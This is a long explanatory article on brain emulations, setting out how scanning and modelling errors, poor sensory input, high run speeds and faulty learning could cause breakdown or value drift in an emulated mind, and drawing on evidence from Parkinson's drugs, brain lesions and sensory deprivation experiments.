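# Psychological and value change in brain emulations

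## What a brain emulation is and how its mind could change

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Writers also call it an upload, a whole brain emulation or, after the economist Robin Hanson, an "em". Nobody has emulated a human brain or is close to doing so. Most writing on the subject is about how to build an emulation and how emulations would affect the economy. Much less is about whether an emulated person would stay sane and keep caring about the same things.

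The usual technical definition of a brain emulation comes from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts it. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. The report illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style and express her opinions. If someone asks about a childhood memory she never wrote down, the model will most likely invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the brain behind it, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it isn't there.

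Unlike a language model, which can imitate a calm person indefinitely, an emulation has the person's own machinery for fear, boredom and loneliness. Evidence from humans is therefore relevant to how an emulation's mind could change. If solitary confinement damages people, there is at least a presumption that it would damage the emulation too. The strength of that presumption depends on fidelity, meaning how closely the emulation's workings and behaviour match those of the original brain. Zanichelli and colleagues treat fidelity as a matter of degree, separate from whether a model qualifies as an emulation, so an emulation can have low fidelity.

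### From a brain to a running mind

The work would start while the person is alive, with recordings of the brain's activity. After death, technicians would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image every section. Software would trace each neuron from one section to the next, and people would correct its mistakes. The result would be a connectome, a wiring diagram that shows which neurons connect to which. Electron microscopes, the standard tool, show the shapes of neurons and where they connect, but little about the receptors and ion channels that determine what each connection does.

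Modellers then give every neuron and connection a set of equations and tune the equations until the model reproduces the recorded activity. Finally, the model needs a virtual body in a virtual world so that it can sense and act. Events in that world have to stimulate the right sensory neurons, and the model's outputs have to move the body. The simulation also has to supply the hormones and other chemical signals that a body would produce.

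Because scanning destroys the brain, nobody could compare the copy with the living original. Any check for changes would have to rely on recordings made before the scan and on the judgement of people who knew the person.

### Where the work stands

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Complete connectomes exist for the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and for the fruit fly, which has about 140,000. The human brain has about 86 billion. The largest piece of human brain tissue imaged at the level of single connections is roughly a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. Reviewers had fully corrected the digital reconstructions of 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

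Recordings lag further behind. No team has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm, and most recordings last minutes or hours. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion to the report, the main barrier is the lack of good experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms. In every species, according to the main report, recordings are shorter than the animal's lifespan by a factor of at least a hundred to a thousand. A model that fits such data may therefore correctly predict a brain's activity over the next second but not how the mind changes over the next year.

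The best-known recent demonstration is a virtual fruit fly that Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, showed in a video in March 2026. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean imaginary dust off itself, walks on and eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the method. The brain model has about 140,000 very simple neurons and roughly 50 million connections, taken from a real fly's connectome, and it drives a simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate the matching sensory neurons and the brain model updates. A few of its output neurons then send commands such as "turn" or "groom", and the body moves, which changes what the fly senses next.

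Eon acknowledges that its virtual fly leaves a lot out. The walking comes from controllers that were already trained to imitate real flies. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from brain to body, but the model uses only a handful of them, with hand-picked settings for how strongly each one acts. What the virtual fly sees barely affects what it does. It also cannot learn. Eon says that "internal state, plasticity, learning, hormonal changes are largely missing" (plasticity is the capacity of connections to strengthen or weaken with experience). Hunger, for example, changes how a real fly responds to the same sugar, but the virtual fly has almost no internal states of this kind.

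About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk, The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told the magazine that the same might be possible with any random network. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, who co-wrote the 2025 report, agreed that Eon's model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

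If a skilled body can produce lifelike behaviour even with the wrong brain, as with the worm-brained fly, then such behaviour is weak evidence that an emulation is faithful. For a human emulation, fluent and friendly conversation would likewise be weak evidence that it has the mind of the person it was meant to copy.

### Starting errors, breakdown and drift

The simplest failure is for an emulation to differ slightly from the original person from the start, because the scan or the model left something out. Steven Byrnes, who tries to work out the brain's algorithms, lists possible omissions in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). For example, an animal that feels sick a few hours after eating a new food will later avoid it. This probably depends on two chemical changes in certain neurons that begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste. One fades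 after about three hours and the other after about eight. A laboratory that describes neurons by their response to the last few seconds of input would miss these changes. Another example is a large family of receptors that set off chains of reactions inside the cell, which can have almost any effect over almost any span of time.

Byrnes concludes that copying a brain neuron by neuron, without understanding it, probably won't work. Hanson argues the opposite in *The Age of Em*, which Byrnes quotes. He says that evolution shaped the brain to process signals reliably, so the parts that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from everything else in the cell. He also points out that artificial ears and eyes already work without reproducing every detail of the originals, which is decent evidence about fast sensory signals. But several of Byrnes's examples unfold over hours, as do moods and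 appetites, so a copy could reproduce perception and speech and still miss a good part of the person's temperament.

Systematic errors, which go in the same direction everywhere, can do more harm than random errors of the same size. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 inputs and the scan misjudges the strength of each by about 20%, at random. The errors mostly cancel, so the average over all the inputs is off by only about 0.2% (20% divided by the square root of 10,000). If the model instead makes every input 20% too strong, the average is off by the full 20%. A single wrong equation, applied to billions of connections, would produce a systematic error.

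An emulation could also start as an excellent copy and later suffer a breakdown, meaning a loss of normal mental function such as psychosis, severe depression or confusion. The cause may be the emulation's living conditions rather than a copying error. Even a perfect copy of a healthy person would struggle if its virtual body felt numb or it had nobody to talk to.

Value drift is a gradual change in what a mind cares about, and it can happen without mental illness. It happens to ordinary people all the time, as when they lose interest in a cause or come to side with their new neighbours after ten years abroad. In an emulation, this is the change most likely to go unnoticed, because a comparison with the original on the first day would come too early to catch it and a psychiatrist would find nothing wrong.

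The emulated fly does not drift, because experience does not change it. The same might be true of early human emulations. The researcher who writes as davidad, author of a plan to produce human uploads before 2040, has said that emulations made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. By one forum user's account, he has also said that the result might resemble H.M., a patient who could not form new memories. Such an emulation might be stable, but it could not spend months mastering a new subject. Most of the uses that people have in mind require the ability to learn in this way, which also allows an emulation's values to change.

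### Why people want to run one fast

Some of the concern is for the emulated person, who would be the one to suffer. Much of the rest comes from AI risk. In November 2023 davidad, Sandberg, the researcher Lisa Thiergart and a forum user called jacobjacob discussed davidad's plan in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*. jacobjacob said the promise was that the world could "simply" run alignment researchers (people who work on getting AI systems to do what humans intend) faster, without having to slow AI down or make the researchers more productive. A mind of human origin might also be easier to trust than a language model. Byrnes has doubts about the route but thinks that a faithful upload of one smart and kind adult, which nobody could modify, would leave the world in a "pretty great" position.

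Others doubt that it would. Davidad wrote under the dialogue that he no longer works on uploading partly because he does not think it would save the world. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that an uploaded human would be mostly aligned "in a sense" but warns that such a person would be both very powerful and cut off from humanity.

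The hopeful case for brain emulation assumes that a trusted person stays trustworthy after being emulated. A mental breakdown would waste the project's money and hurt someone badly. Value drift could be worse, because the project would end up with a fast, capable mind whose values had changed but which everyone still trusted.

Speed makes both problems harder to watch for. The relation is simple:

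subjective time = speed factor × clock time

Subjective time is time as the emulated person experiences it. At a speed factor of 1,000, one day outside is about 2.7 years inside. If staff leave at six on Friday evening and return at nine on Monday morning, the emulation spends about seven years alone. The table converts five cases to clock time at that speed. The first four happened to real people, and the last is the fictional case of Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a play by Karel Čapek, whom philosophers use as an example when they argue about very long lives.

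| Case | Time lived through | Clock time at a speed factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory deprivation in a laboratory | 3 days | 4.3 minutes |
| Staying awake | 264 hours | 16 minutes |
| Solitary confinement | 1 year | 8.8 hours |
| Mars-500, a simulated flight to Mars | 520 days | 12.5 hours |
| The life of Elina Makropulos | 342 years | 125 days |

A harm that takes a year to develop in a prisoner could therefore develop in an emulation within one working day, though the arithmetic doesn't show whether it would develop at all.

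Emulations that run much faster than humans may also come late. The online summary of the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that a human-scale model needs about 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. If that runs an emulation at human speed, a speed factor of 1,000 would need about 10<sup>22</sup>. The first emulations could easily run at human speed or slower, in which case their problems would develop slowly enough for people to notice.

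### Would an emulation go insane anyway?

In *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, Eli Dourado, a former student of Hanson's, argues that none of this planning will matter. He says that human minds evolved for the Paleolithic and already cope badly with modern life, and that 15% of people in developed countries are severely depressed. He argues that going from a modern city to existence as software is a far bigger change than going from foraging to the city. He accepts that engineers could supply some of what is missing, such as the signals a brain receives after sunlight, exercise or a good diet. But for every factor they think of, he expects "perhaps thousands" they never considered. He concludes that emulations will "almost certainly go insane", and he doubts that later attempts would do much better.

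Dourado's argument relies on the number of missing factors, and he says almost nothing about how much each one matters. Suppose n things are missing and each independently has a chance p of causing a breakdown. The chance of staying sane is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With a thousand missing factors, that chance is about one in 23,000 if p is one in a hundred, and Dourado is right. If p is one in 100,000, it is 99%. He doesn't estimate p. Real factors would not be independent either, since a single bad one, such as total isolation, might cause most of the harm.

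Dourado's own example also weakens his argument. The move from foraging to office work changed diet, light, exercise, sleep and company all at once, without anyone planning it, yet by his figure 85% of people avoided severe depression. (The 15% looks closer to the share of people who have a depressive episode at some point in their lives than to the share who are depressed at any one time, so the share who are well at any one time would be even higher.) Dourado can answer that becoming software is a much larger change, and it is, but then his argument depends on which particular things are lost rather than how many.

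Commenters on the 2023 dialogue had a similar dispute. One, jbash, wrote that anyone who wants to keep an upload sane, or even talk to it, must give it some illusion of a body and of a comprehensible, stimulating world. Another thought this overstated, because some injured people have lost movement and feeling in almost all of their body, and although they are unhappy about it, they are still sane and can communicate. Jbash called this fair but added that very few people have lost every rich source of sensation as well as movement, and that nobody is quite sure what goes on in the minds of those who have.

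The reply seriously weakens the idea that sanity requires a full working body, and studies of paralysed people help show how far the reply holds. It is less reassuring about an emulation with poor sight and hearing. Someone with a broken neck normally still sees, hears, tastes and feels their own face, and their living body still supplies their brain with hormones. An early emulation might have only crude versions of these senses and of the hormone supply.

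Neither side can appeal to an actual emulation, so the argument has to go through human cases that share one feature with an emulation's life. Three questions help to decide how far each case carries over:

- Does an emulation share the harmful ingredient? A prisoner in solitary confinement has a small cell, bad food, frightening guards and no company. An emulation might have only the last of these, and if the food and the guards did the harm, the case says little about software.
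- Can software remove it? An engineer can give an emulation a bigger room by changing a number. Nobody can make people outside think a thousand times faster, so the long wait for their replies would remain.
- Does the harm grow with subjective time? If it levels off after the first week, a high speed factor only brings that week forward. If it keeps building, a fast emulation could pass the limits of all human experience before anyone outside has looked in.

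## Parkinson's drugs, brain stimulation and tumours: small changes in the brain

Any emulation will contain errors, and nobody knows how large they can be before the emulated person's character changes. The closest evidence comes from patients in whom a drug, an electrode or a tumour altered one part of how the brain works and left most of the rest unaffected.

### Dopamine drugs and compulsive behaviour

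Parkinson's disease kills many of the neurons that make dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement and learn what is rewarding. Patients may take levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or dopamine agonists, which activate dopamine receptors directly. Agonists help people move, but some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Doctors call these problems impulse control disorders.

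In 2010 Daniel Weintraub of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues published a survey of 3,090 patients in routine care, each assessed once. According to HealthDay's *Impulse Control Disorders Common in Parkinson's Disease*, 13.6% had at least one of the four disorders. The rate was 17.1% among patients taking an agonist and 6.9% among those not taking one. Boehringer Ingelheim, which sells one of the agonists, paid for part of the study, but any bias from that funding would favour a low figure.

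A survey like this misses people whose disorder has ended or not yet begun. *Data from: Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2019) describes a French study that interviewed 411 patients every year for up to five years. Among patients who began without a disorder, an estimated 51.5% of those who had ever taken an agonist developed a disorder within five years, compared with 12.4% of those who never had. Risk was higher with higher doses and with longer treatment.

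The direction of this effect is much better established than its size. The second percentage above is uncertain because it rests on few cases. MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s patients may be higher than thought* reports that only 4 of the 94 new cases had never used an agonist. Age may also explain part of the gap, since doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who are more prone to these disorders. Other studies give quite different rates. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found a disorder in 15.4% of agonist users in Luxembourg. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson’s disease* draws on the ICARUS study, which found one in 26.5% to 29.3% of all its patients at any given time.

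Parkinson's damages the brain, so the disease might be responsible for some of this. But people with pituitary tumours, growths on a gland beneath the brain, take the same class of drug to control a hormone. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* (Bilbao, Serralunga and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of such patients and found that the odds of a disorder were about 2.4 times higher with an agonist than without. The clearest increases were in compulsive sexual behaviour and in "punding", the pointless repetition of an activity. The increase in gambling could have been due to chance. Bilbao and colleagues rate the risk of confounding as serious, but Parkinson's disease cannot explain the results.

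An agonist pushes one chemical system the same way wherever it acts, without rewiring the brain, and a slightly over-responsive receptor equation would do something similar in an emulation. Which receptors the drug affects seems to matter a great deal. Corvol found no strong link with levodopa, although Weintraub's survey did. The risk was highest with two agonists, pramipexole and ropinirole. But nobody has measured how much extra receptor activation it takes to make someone a compulsive gambler, so an engineer can't tell from these studies whether an error of 1% or 20% would be safe.

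The effect of a modelling error would probably differ between emulated people, and the same error could be harmless in one and ruinous in another. Nearly half of the French patients who took an agonist went five years without an impulse control disorder. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, found that those affected were more likely to have a history of such problems and to have been impulsive before they fell ill.

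Stopping the drug often helps, though slowly. The American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson’s Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018) reports that the French team followed 30 affected people who stopped, and half no longer had the disorder after a year. Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues report a worse outcome in *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, where 53.8% of affected patients still had a disorder after an average of 4.4 years. Most of those patients probably stayed on the drug, because withdrawing it was an option for only about a fifth of them. If habits outlast their cause, correcting a faulty equation would not immediately undo what an emulation had learned while the fault was there.

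Someone would also have to notice the fault. Laura Boylan, a neurologist who wrote an editorial on the French study, said that patients may feel ashamed, may not connect the behaviour with their illness or may not consider it a problem. Relatives are an uncertain check. In *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease*, Staubo, Størset and colleagues (2026) had 42 patients and their caregivers fill in the same questionnaires separately. On average the two groups gave similar answers, whereas an earlier Swiss study had found that patients under-reported several problems. But some pairs disagreed widely. Five patients scored above the threshold for a disorder on their own answers, but three of them did not on their caregivers' answers. The sample is small, but it suggests that asking the family whether an emulation seems like the same person would be an unreliable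 check.

### Brain stimulation, tumours and lesions

Deep brain stimulation is more like a modelling error in one respect, because doctors can change its settings and watch what happens. A surgeon implants electrodes that send regular pulses into a chosen region, most often to treat Parkinson's. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a 62-year-old man treated this way. Stimulation relieved his symptoms but made him manic, and he ran up debts. With the stimulator off, he was rational but bedridden, and in that state he chose to have it switched back on and to live in a psychiatric hospital.

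Cases like this one persuaded many ethicists that stimulation changes personality. Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen tested that belief in 2018 by reviewing more than 1,500 articles. They found that theoretical papers had multiplied while few studies had collected data from patients, and they called this a speculative bubble. They asked for more studies and better ways to measure change, but did not conclude that personality stays the same.

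Jonathan Pugh and colleagues replied that claims about personality change had been overstated but shouldn't be dismissed. They doubted that the trials Gilbert's group wanted could show whether stimulation changes personality directly. A patient who can suddenly walk again may leave a marriage or a job mainly because of the recovery, not because the current altered their personality. Pugh and colleagues also argued that the moral importance of the changes matters more than their cause. That is reasonable for ethics, but an engineer building an emulation needs to know the cause. If the current changed the patient, a small error in an emulation's signals might have a similar effect. If the patient changed because of the recovery, the more relevant risk is new circumstances, which every emulation would face. Present evidence shows that stimulation can change mood and impulse control in some people,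 but how often it changes lasting character is unknown.

The best single case for a direct physical cause involves a tumour. In 2003 Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a 40-year-old teacher who began collecting child pornography and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. A court gave him a choice between treatment and prison. He wanted to avoid prison, but the treatment programme expelled him because he kept propositioning people there. The night before his sentencing he went to hospital with a headache, and a scan showed a large tumour pressing on the right orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that is involved in judging rewards and restraining impulses. After surgeons removed it, the urges went away and he eventually returned home. Months later he was secretly collecting pornography again. A scan showed that the tumour had regrown, and surgeons operated again.

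The timing makes coincidence unlikely. But he had been interested in pornography since adolescence, though by his own account never in children, so the tumour may have released or redirected an existing tendency. He also knew throughout that what he was doing was wrong, so he might have passed a test of his values that relied on moral questions.

In a 2018 study, Ryan Darby and colleagues mapped the brain lesions (areas of damage) of 17 people whose criminal behaviour had begun after the damage. The lesions were in different places, and no region was damaged in all 17 people. The team then used scans of healthy people to find which areas normally work together with each damaged spot. All 17 lesions belonged to one network, which includes areas involved in moral judgement, weighing rewards and understanding other people's minds. They found the same result in 23 further cases where it was less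 certain that the criminal behaviour began after the damage. This suggests that an error in an emulation could alter conduct without being in one special "moral" region, and that some regions require far more care than others.

Darby's team started from people who had committed crimes, so their study can't show how often a lesion in this network leads to crime. Other evidence suggests that it rarely does. In 1996 Jordan Grafman and colleagues compared 279 Vietnam veterans who had penetrating head wounds with 57 uninjured veterans. Families and friends reported more aggression in men with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes, but it was mostly verbal rather than physical.

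Some people keep their character after losing far more of their brain. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. Doctors at Johns Hopkins who reported on 58 such children in 1997 were struck by how well personality and sense of humour survived. Young brains adapt unusually well, and in many of these children the removed half had worked badly for years, so we shouldn't expect the same of an adult. Still, the amount of brain affected is evidently a poor guide to how much a person will change, since a few milligrams of pramipexole a day can change an adult's conduct, while a child can lose a hemisphere and remain recognisably the same.

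### Random and systematic errors

The difference between random and systematic errors helps to explain this. In *Faithful simulation*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky worries that a "tiny systematic skew" in how a system models serotonin, another chemical messenger, could turn an uploaded human into a psychopath. Such a skew would arise if every simulated synapse (a connection between two neurons) released slightly too much serotonin.

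Random errors cancel even more thoroughly over a whole brain than over the inputs to one neuron. The human brain has very roughly 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. Suppose the model gets the strength of each one wrong by about 10%, at random and independently. The error in the average strength is then

10% ÷ √(10<sup>14</sup>) = 0.1 ÷ 10<sup>7</sup> = 10<sup>−8</sup>

or a millionth of one per cent. Now suppose that every synapse is just 1% too strong. The average is also 1% too strong, however many synapses there are. The individual errors are ten times smaller than before, but the shift in the average is a million times larger.

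Real errors would rarely be fully independent. One batch of brain tissue might stain badly, or the software might mismeasure every synapse of a certain shape. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error in the average over N synapses is the typical individual error multiplied by √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N). With individual errors of 10% and a correlation of one in 10,000, the error in the average is 0.1%, which is 100,000 times what it would be if the errors were independent.

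Random errors alone can also produce a systematic error. Suppose some effect in the brain is proportional to the square of synaptic strength. A synapse 10% too strong then has 1.21 times its proper effect, and one 10% too weak has 0.81 times. The average is 1.01, so errors in strength that average to zero still make the effect 1% too large on average.

| Error at each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses | Resulting shift in the average |
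|---|---|
| 10%, independent | 0.000001% |
| 10%, with a correlation of one in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 10%, independent, where the effect grows with the square of strength | 1% |
| 1%, all in the same direction | 1% |

Nobody knows whether a 1% shift in synaptic strength would change anyone. Living brains tolerate changes in temperature, blood sugar and caffeine, some of which affect many neurons in the same direction at once. But averages over the whole brain hide local damage. If a memory depended on 100 synapses, independent 10% errors in their strengths would put the average off by about 1%, but a scan that missed some of those synapses might lose the memory.

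The sum does show that checking neurons one at a time is risky. Yudkowsky would like to test faithfulness on single neurons and synapses, up to perhaps two small neighbouring blocks of cortex, partly because testing whole simulated brains for a few seconds each could mean creating and killing a great many people. But he points out that a local test can miss a bias shared across neurons. A change to one neuron may look unimportant because it is smaller than the random jostling caused by heat, yet the same change in every neuron could matter a lot.

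A check that passes any synapse within 10% of its true strength will pass every synapse in a brain with a 1% bias. Averaging the errors of 10,000 synapses would reveal the bias, because the independent errors would average out to about 0.1%. This is a partial remedy, since it requires accurate measurements of the real synapses. An instrument that reads 1% too high would hide the bias.

### When the emulation's activity diverges

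No emulation will match its original spike for spike (a spike is the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends). Yudkowsky thinks the brain is almost certainly chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until two nearly identical brains are in quite different states. Michael London and colleagues found good evidence of this in 2010 by recording from neurons in the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch from the whiskers. They calculated that one extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to, and each of those spikes can cause more.

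London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably carries most of its information in how often neurons fire. If one stray spike disturbs so many neurons, exact spike times are full of noise, and a brain that depended on them could hardly work. An emulation might therefore be a faithful copy without reproducing every spike. Two runs could have completely different sequences of spikes but the same firing rates, much as two weather simulations can differ on every day in July and still produce the same climate.

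An emulation's character might still change. The experiment tested only one brain region in rats, and other circuits may rely on precise timing. Values could also change while firing rates stay stable, since a chance thought can lead someone to make a phone call that leads to a new career. And the argument applies only to random disturbances, not to firing rates that are wrong in the model from the start.

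The philosopher Corry Shores thinks noise is a bigger problem than this. *Misbehaving Machines* (Shores, 2011) cites research suggesting that the brain's noise is what the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot called "wild". In wild noise, extreme events are far more common than a bell curve predicts, and each event goes on affecting later ones at unpredictable intervals. Shores argues that even a perfect copy of a brain might "veer off wildly" from the original, so that the attempt to emulate a particular person produces someone else.

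The problem with this argument is that the original brain has the same noise. If wild noise were enough to turn a perfect copy into a different person, it should do the same to all of us from one year to the next, and most people's character changes much more slowly than that. The noise is also limited, because a neuron can fire only so many times a second. Shores compares the brain to a slot machine and asks whether a faithful copy should give the same results as the original or its own unpredictable ones. For a question about character, the second answer seems right. A good copy can pay out in a different order, but it must have the same odds, and even a slight change in them would make it a bad copy, though nobody might notice in the first few plays.

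Shores has a stronger case on personal identity. Two minds that lead different lives from the moment of copying are hard to regard as one person. But both could be sane and care about the same things.

### Errors in learning

The discussion so far treats the model as fixed, but a useful emulation has to learn. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* gives one argument for leaving slow chemistry out of the model, which is that people react too fast for chemicals to travel far inside a cell. On this view, everything relevant to thought happens at synapses and cell membranes. A commenter objected that most of what we care about takes longer than five minutes, and that thinking for that long may require changes in the synapses.

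In 1953 a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus, a structure needed to form lasting memories, from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M. Afterwards he could keep a number in mind by repeating it, but forgot it once something distracted him. He remained polite and patient, which is further evidence that character can survive severe brain damage. He could also still learn skills. Over several days he became good at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though each day he believed he had never tried it before. An emulation whose connections could not change at all would be worse off than H.M., because it could not even get used to its new body.

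A wrong learning rule may be more dangerous than a missing one, because its effects can accumulate. If a faulty rule strengthened a group of connections by an extra 0.1% each subjective day, after 1,000 days they would be 1.001<sup>1000</sup>, or about 2.7, times their proper strength. At a speed factor of 1,000, that would take one day of clock time. If the daily errors were random, they would typically add up to only about 3%. Real neurons are partly protected from this runaway growth because they scale their connections down when they have been too active for too long. That process takes hours or days, so a modeller working from short recordings could easily leave it out.

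Engineers who don't know the brain's learning rules might instead use machine learning, training a network until the emulation's activity matches the brain recordings they have. Because those recordings are short, the emulation could seem convincingly human for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge as it learned from experience in ways that no human brain does. Even if its first conversation went well, its reaction to a month of disappointment would depend on learning rules that nobody had compared with a person's.

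A participant in the davidad dialogue uses the word "humanish" for systems that resemble people but work differently inside. We know roughly how human minds go wrong and what the signs are, but a humanish mind might go wrong in a way no psychiatrist has seen. The participant expects experiments to reveal the internal differences by checking whether an emulation's responses have the same causes as in a living brain. But the dialogue also contains a warning that endlessly adjusting parameters can make a bad model fit the data very well.

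### Choosing fidelity by testing

Every extra detail in a brain emulation costs money, so Charl Linssen and Randal Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on emulation, propose choosing the level of detail by testing what the emulation does. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (2025), they define fidelity as how closely its results match the original person's across a large set of tests. Some tests would measure network activity, such as how often neurons fire and how closely they synchronise. Others would cover memory, planning, language, manual skill, social understanding and recall of events from the person's own life. An emulation of someone with dyslexia should therefore have dyslexia too.

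Their approach works well where a fault has a clear signature. For example, a simulation advances in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons fire together when they shouldn't. This systematic error comes entirely from the software. It fades as the steps get shorter, so engineers can shorten them until the results stop changing, though this takes more computing.

Character is harder to test. Linssen and Koene accept that passing even a comprehensive set of tests is necessary but not sufficient, and the patients on dopamine drugs show how tests could mislead. Wirth and colleagues found that cognitive decline was less common among patients who had an impulse control disorder at the start of the study than among those who did not (19.2% against 37.1%). The group with the disorder would therefore have done better on tests of memory and reasoning. Questionnaires about character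 may do little better at detecting such problems. Bilbao and colleagues pooled six studies that used a standard impulsiveness scale and found no clear difference between patients who took agonists and people who did not. A compulsive gambler's bank statements are some of the most informative evidence about him, and an emulation would need similar opportunities to misbehave before anyone could learn much from its restraint.

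Linssen and Koene also expect uploading itself to change people. Someone who has left their biological body could reasonably have new needs, desires and goals, which would confuse any comparison with the original. They suggest running the first tests straight after the upload, before the person has had time to adjust. That makes sense as a baseline, but it would miss every fault in learning, so the tests would need repeating later. The builders could then blame any change of personality on the experience of being uploaded, and nobody could prove them wrong from one emulation alone.

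Linssen and Koene recommend running several versions of a model that differ only in settings such as numerical precision or the length of the time jumps. All the versions would have gone through the same upload, so if the coarser ones grew more reckless over a subjective year and the finer ones did not, the settings would be the likely cause. With a mind this sensitive to chance, it would take many runs of each version to be sure, and every run might be a person. Even then, the comparison could not reveal a mechanism that the builders had left out of every version.

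## The McGill sensory deprivation experiments

Even a perfect copy of a brain needs something to see, hear and touch, and an early emulation would probably get far less sensory input than the original person did. In 1951, Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University in Montreal began studying how monotonous surroundings affect healthy people. According to *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada* (Zubek, 1972), the researchers wanted to understand "brainwashing", then a new word from the Korean War, and why people who watch radar screens for hours stop noticing things.

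William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott published the first results in 1954. They paid 22 male students $20 a day to lie on a comfortable bed in a small lit cubicle, day and night, for as long as they would stay. Translucent goggles let in light but reduced the view to a uniform glow. Cotton gloves and cardboard cuffs that reached past the fingertips took away most of the sense of touch. A foam pillow and the hum of an air conditioner masked other sounds. The students got up only to eat and use the toilet.

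Although the pay was good, few students stayed longer than two or three days. *Twilight of the Brain*, a Time magazine report from the period, says that some left after one day and others lasted six. They slept at first, then became restless and began to whistle, sing and talk to themselves. Many tried to think about their studies but couldn't concentrate. They were so short of stimulation that some repeatedly asked to hear a recording of an old stock market report.

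The students also did worse on mental tests than people who had not been in the cubicle. Time reported that their arithmetic fell to primary-school level, which is probably an exaggeration. HumRRO, a research office that worked for the US Army and ran its own isolation experiments, wrote in 1962 that the decline at McGill was far from overwhelming in size or consistency.

The hallucinations attracted the most attention. Several early subjects mentioned something like dreaming while awake, so the team began asking about it. All of the next 14 students saw dots, lines or simple shapes with their eyes closed. Eleven saw patterns like wallpaper, seven saw separate figures or objects, and three saw whole scenes, such as a procession of squirrels carrying sacks across a snowfield. A few heard voices or music, and one felt pellets from a tiny rocket ship hit his arm.

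*Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (Doane, 1955), a McGill doctoral thesis, reports that nine of 13 new subjects hallucinated. The first images appeared after 31 hours on average, but one man saw something after half an hour and another only after 55 hours. Of 29 earlier subjects, 18 could say when their hallucinations began, which was after 33 hours on average. Four were sure they had seen nothing, and the rest were unsure of the time or of whether they had been awake. Subjects had little control over what they saw. One man tried to see a bottle of beer at the experimenter's request, but saw an empty bottle, upside down.

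The hallucinations ended as soon as the mask came off, but surfaces then seemed to shimmer, and floorboards and straight lines seemed to curve. Most of these effects passed within 20 minutes. They are the least secure of the McGill findings, because other laboratories looked for them and did not find them. Zubek's group at the University of Manitoba saw no serious distortions even after 14 days. He suspected that an unusual combination of procedure, personality and motivation had produced the McGill results. Doane found clear changes on four of 21 measures of vision, where chance alone would produce about one, so the effect was probably real but smaller than the students' descriptions suggest.

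Scott also tested whether isolation makes people easier to persuade. He played students recorded talks arguing that ghosts and telepathy are real, and the isolated students' beliefs changed more than those of students who heard the talks in ordinary conditions. Myers, Murphy and colleagues found a similar effect in soldiers after days in a dark, quiet cubicle, as described in *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (1966), but simple propaganda worked mainly on the less intelligent soldiers. The soldiers also became more eager to hear information that contradicted their beliefs. An emulation in a dull virtual world, with one operator to talk to, might come to share the operator's opinions without showing any sign of illness.

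### Darkness and fog

Jack Vernon's group at Princeton kept volunteers in a dark, soundproof room for 48 hours to remove as much sensory input as it could. The volunteers reported few hallucinations and learned some material faster than people who had gone about their normal lives. When Vernon and a colleague interviewed four of them afterwards, none reported trouble focusing, unusually strong colours or a loss of depth perception. Later Princeton experiments found poorer coordination and colour vision, but nothing as dramatic as the effects reported from Montreal.

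The Princeton experiments reduced the amount of sensory input, whereas the McGill students received plenty of light and sound, but without any pattern. Their experience was closer to sitting in bright fog than in a dark room. Samson (1966), in a McMaster University thesis, wrote that most of the evidence indicated that unpatterned input had stronger effects than darkness and silence. He suggested that sensory cells may be more spontaneously active in the dark than under steady stimulation, so the brain of someone in a dark room still receives an irregular signal. He also thought people might simply be more used to the dark.

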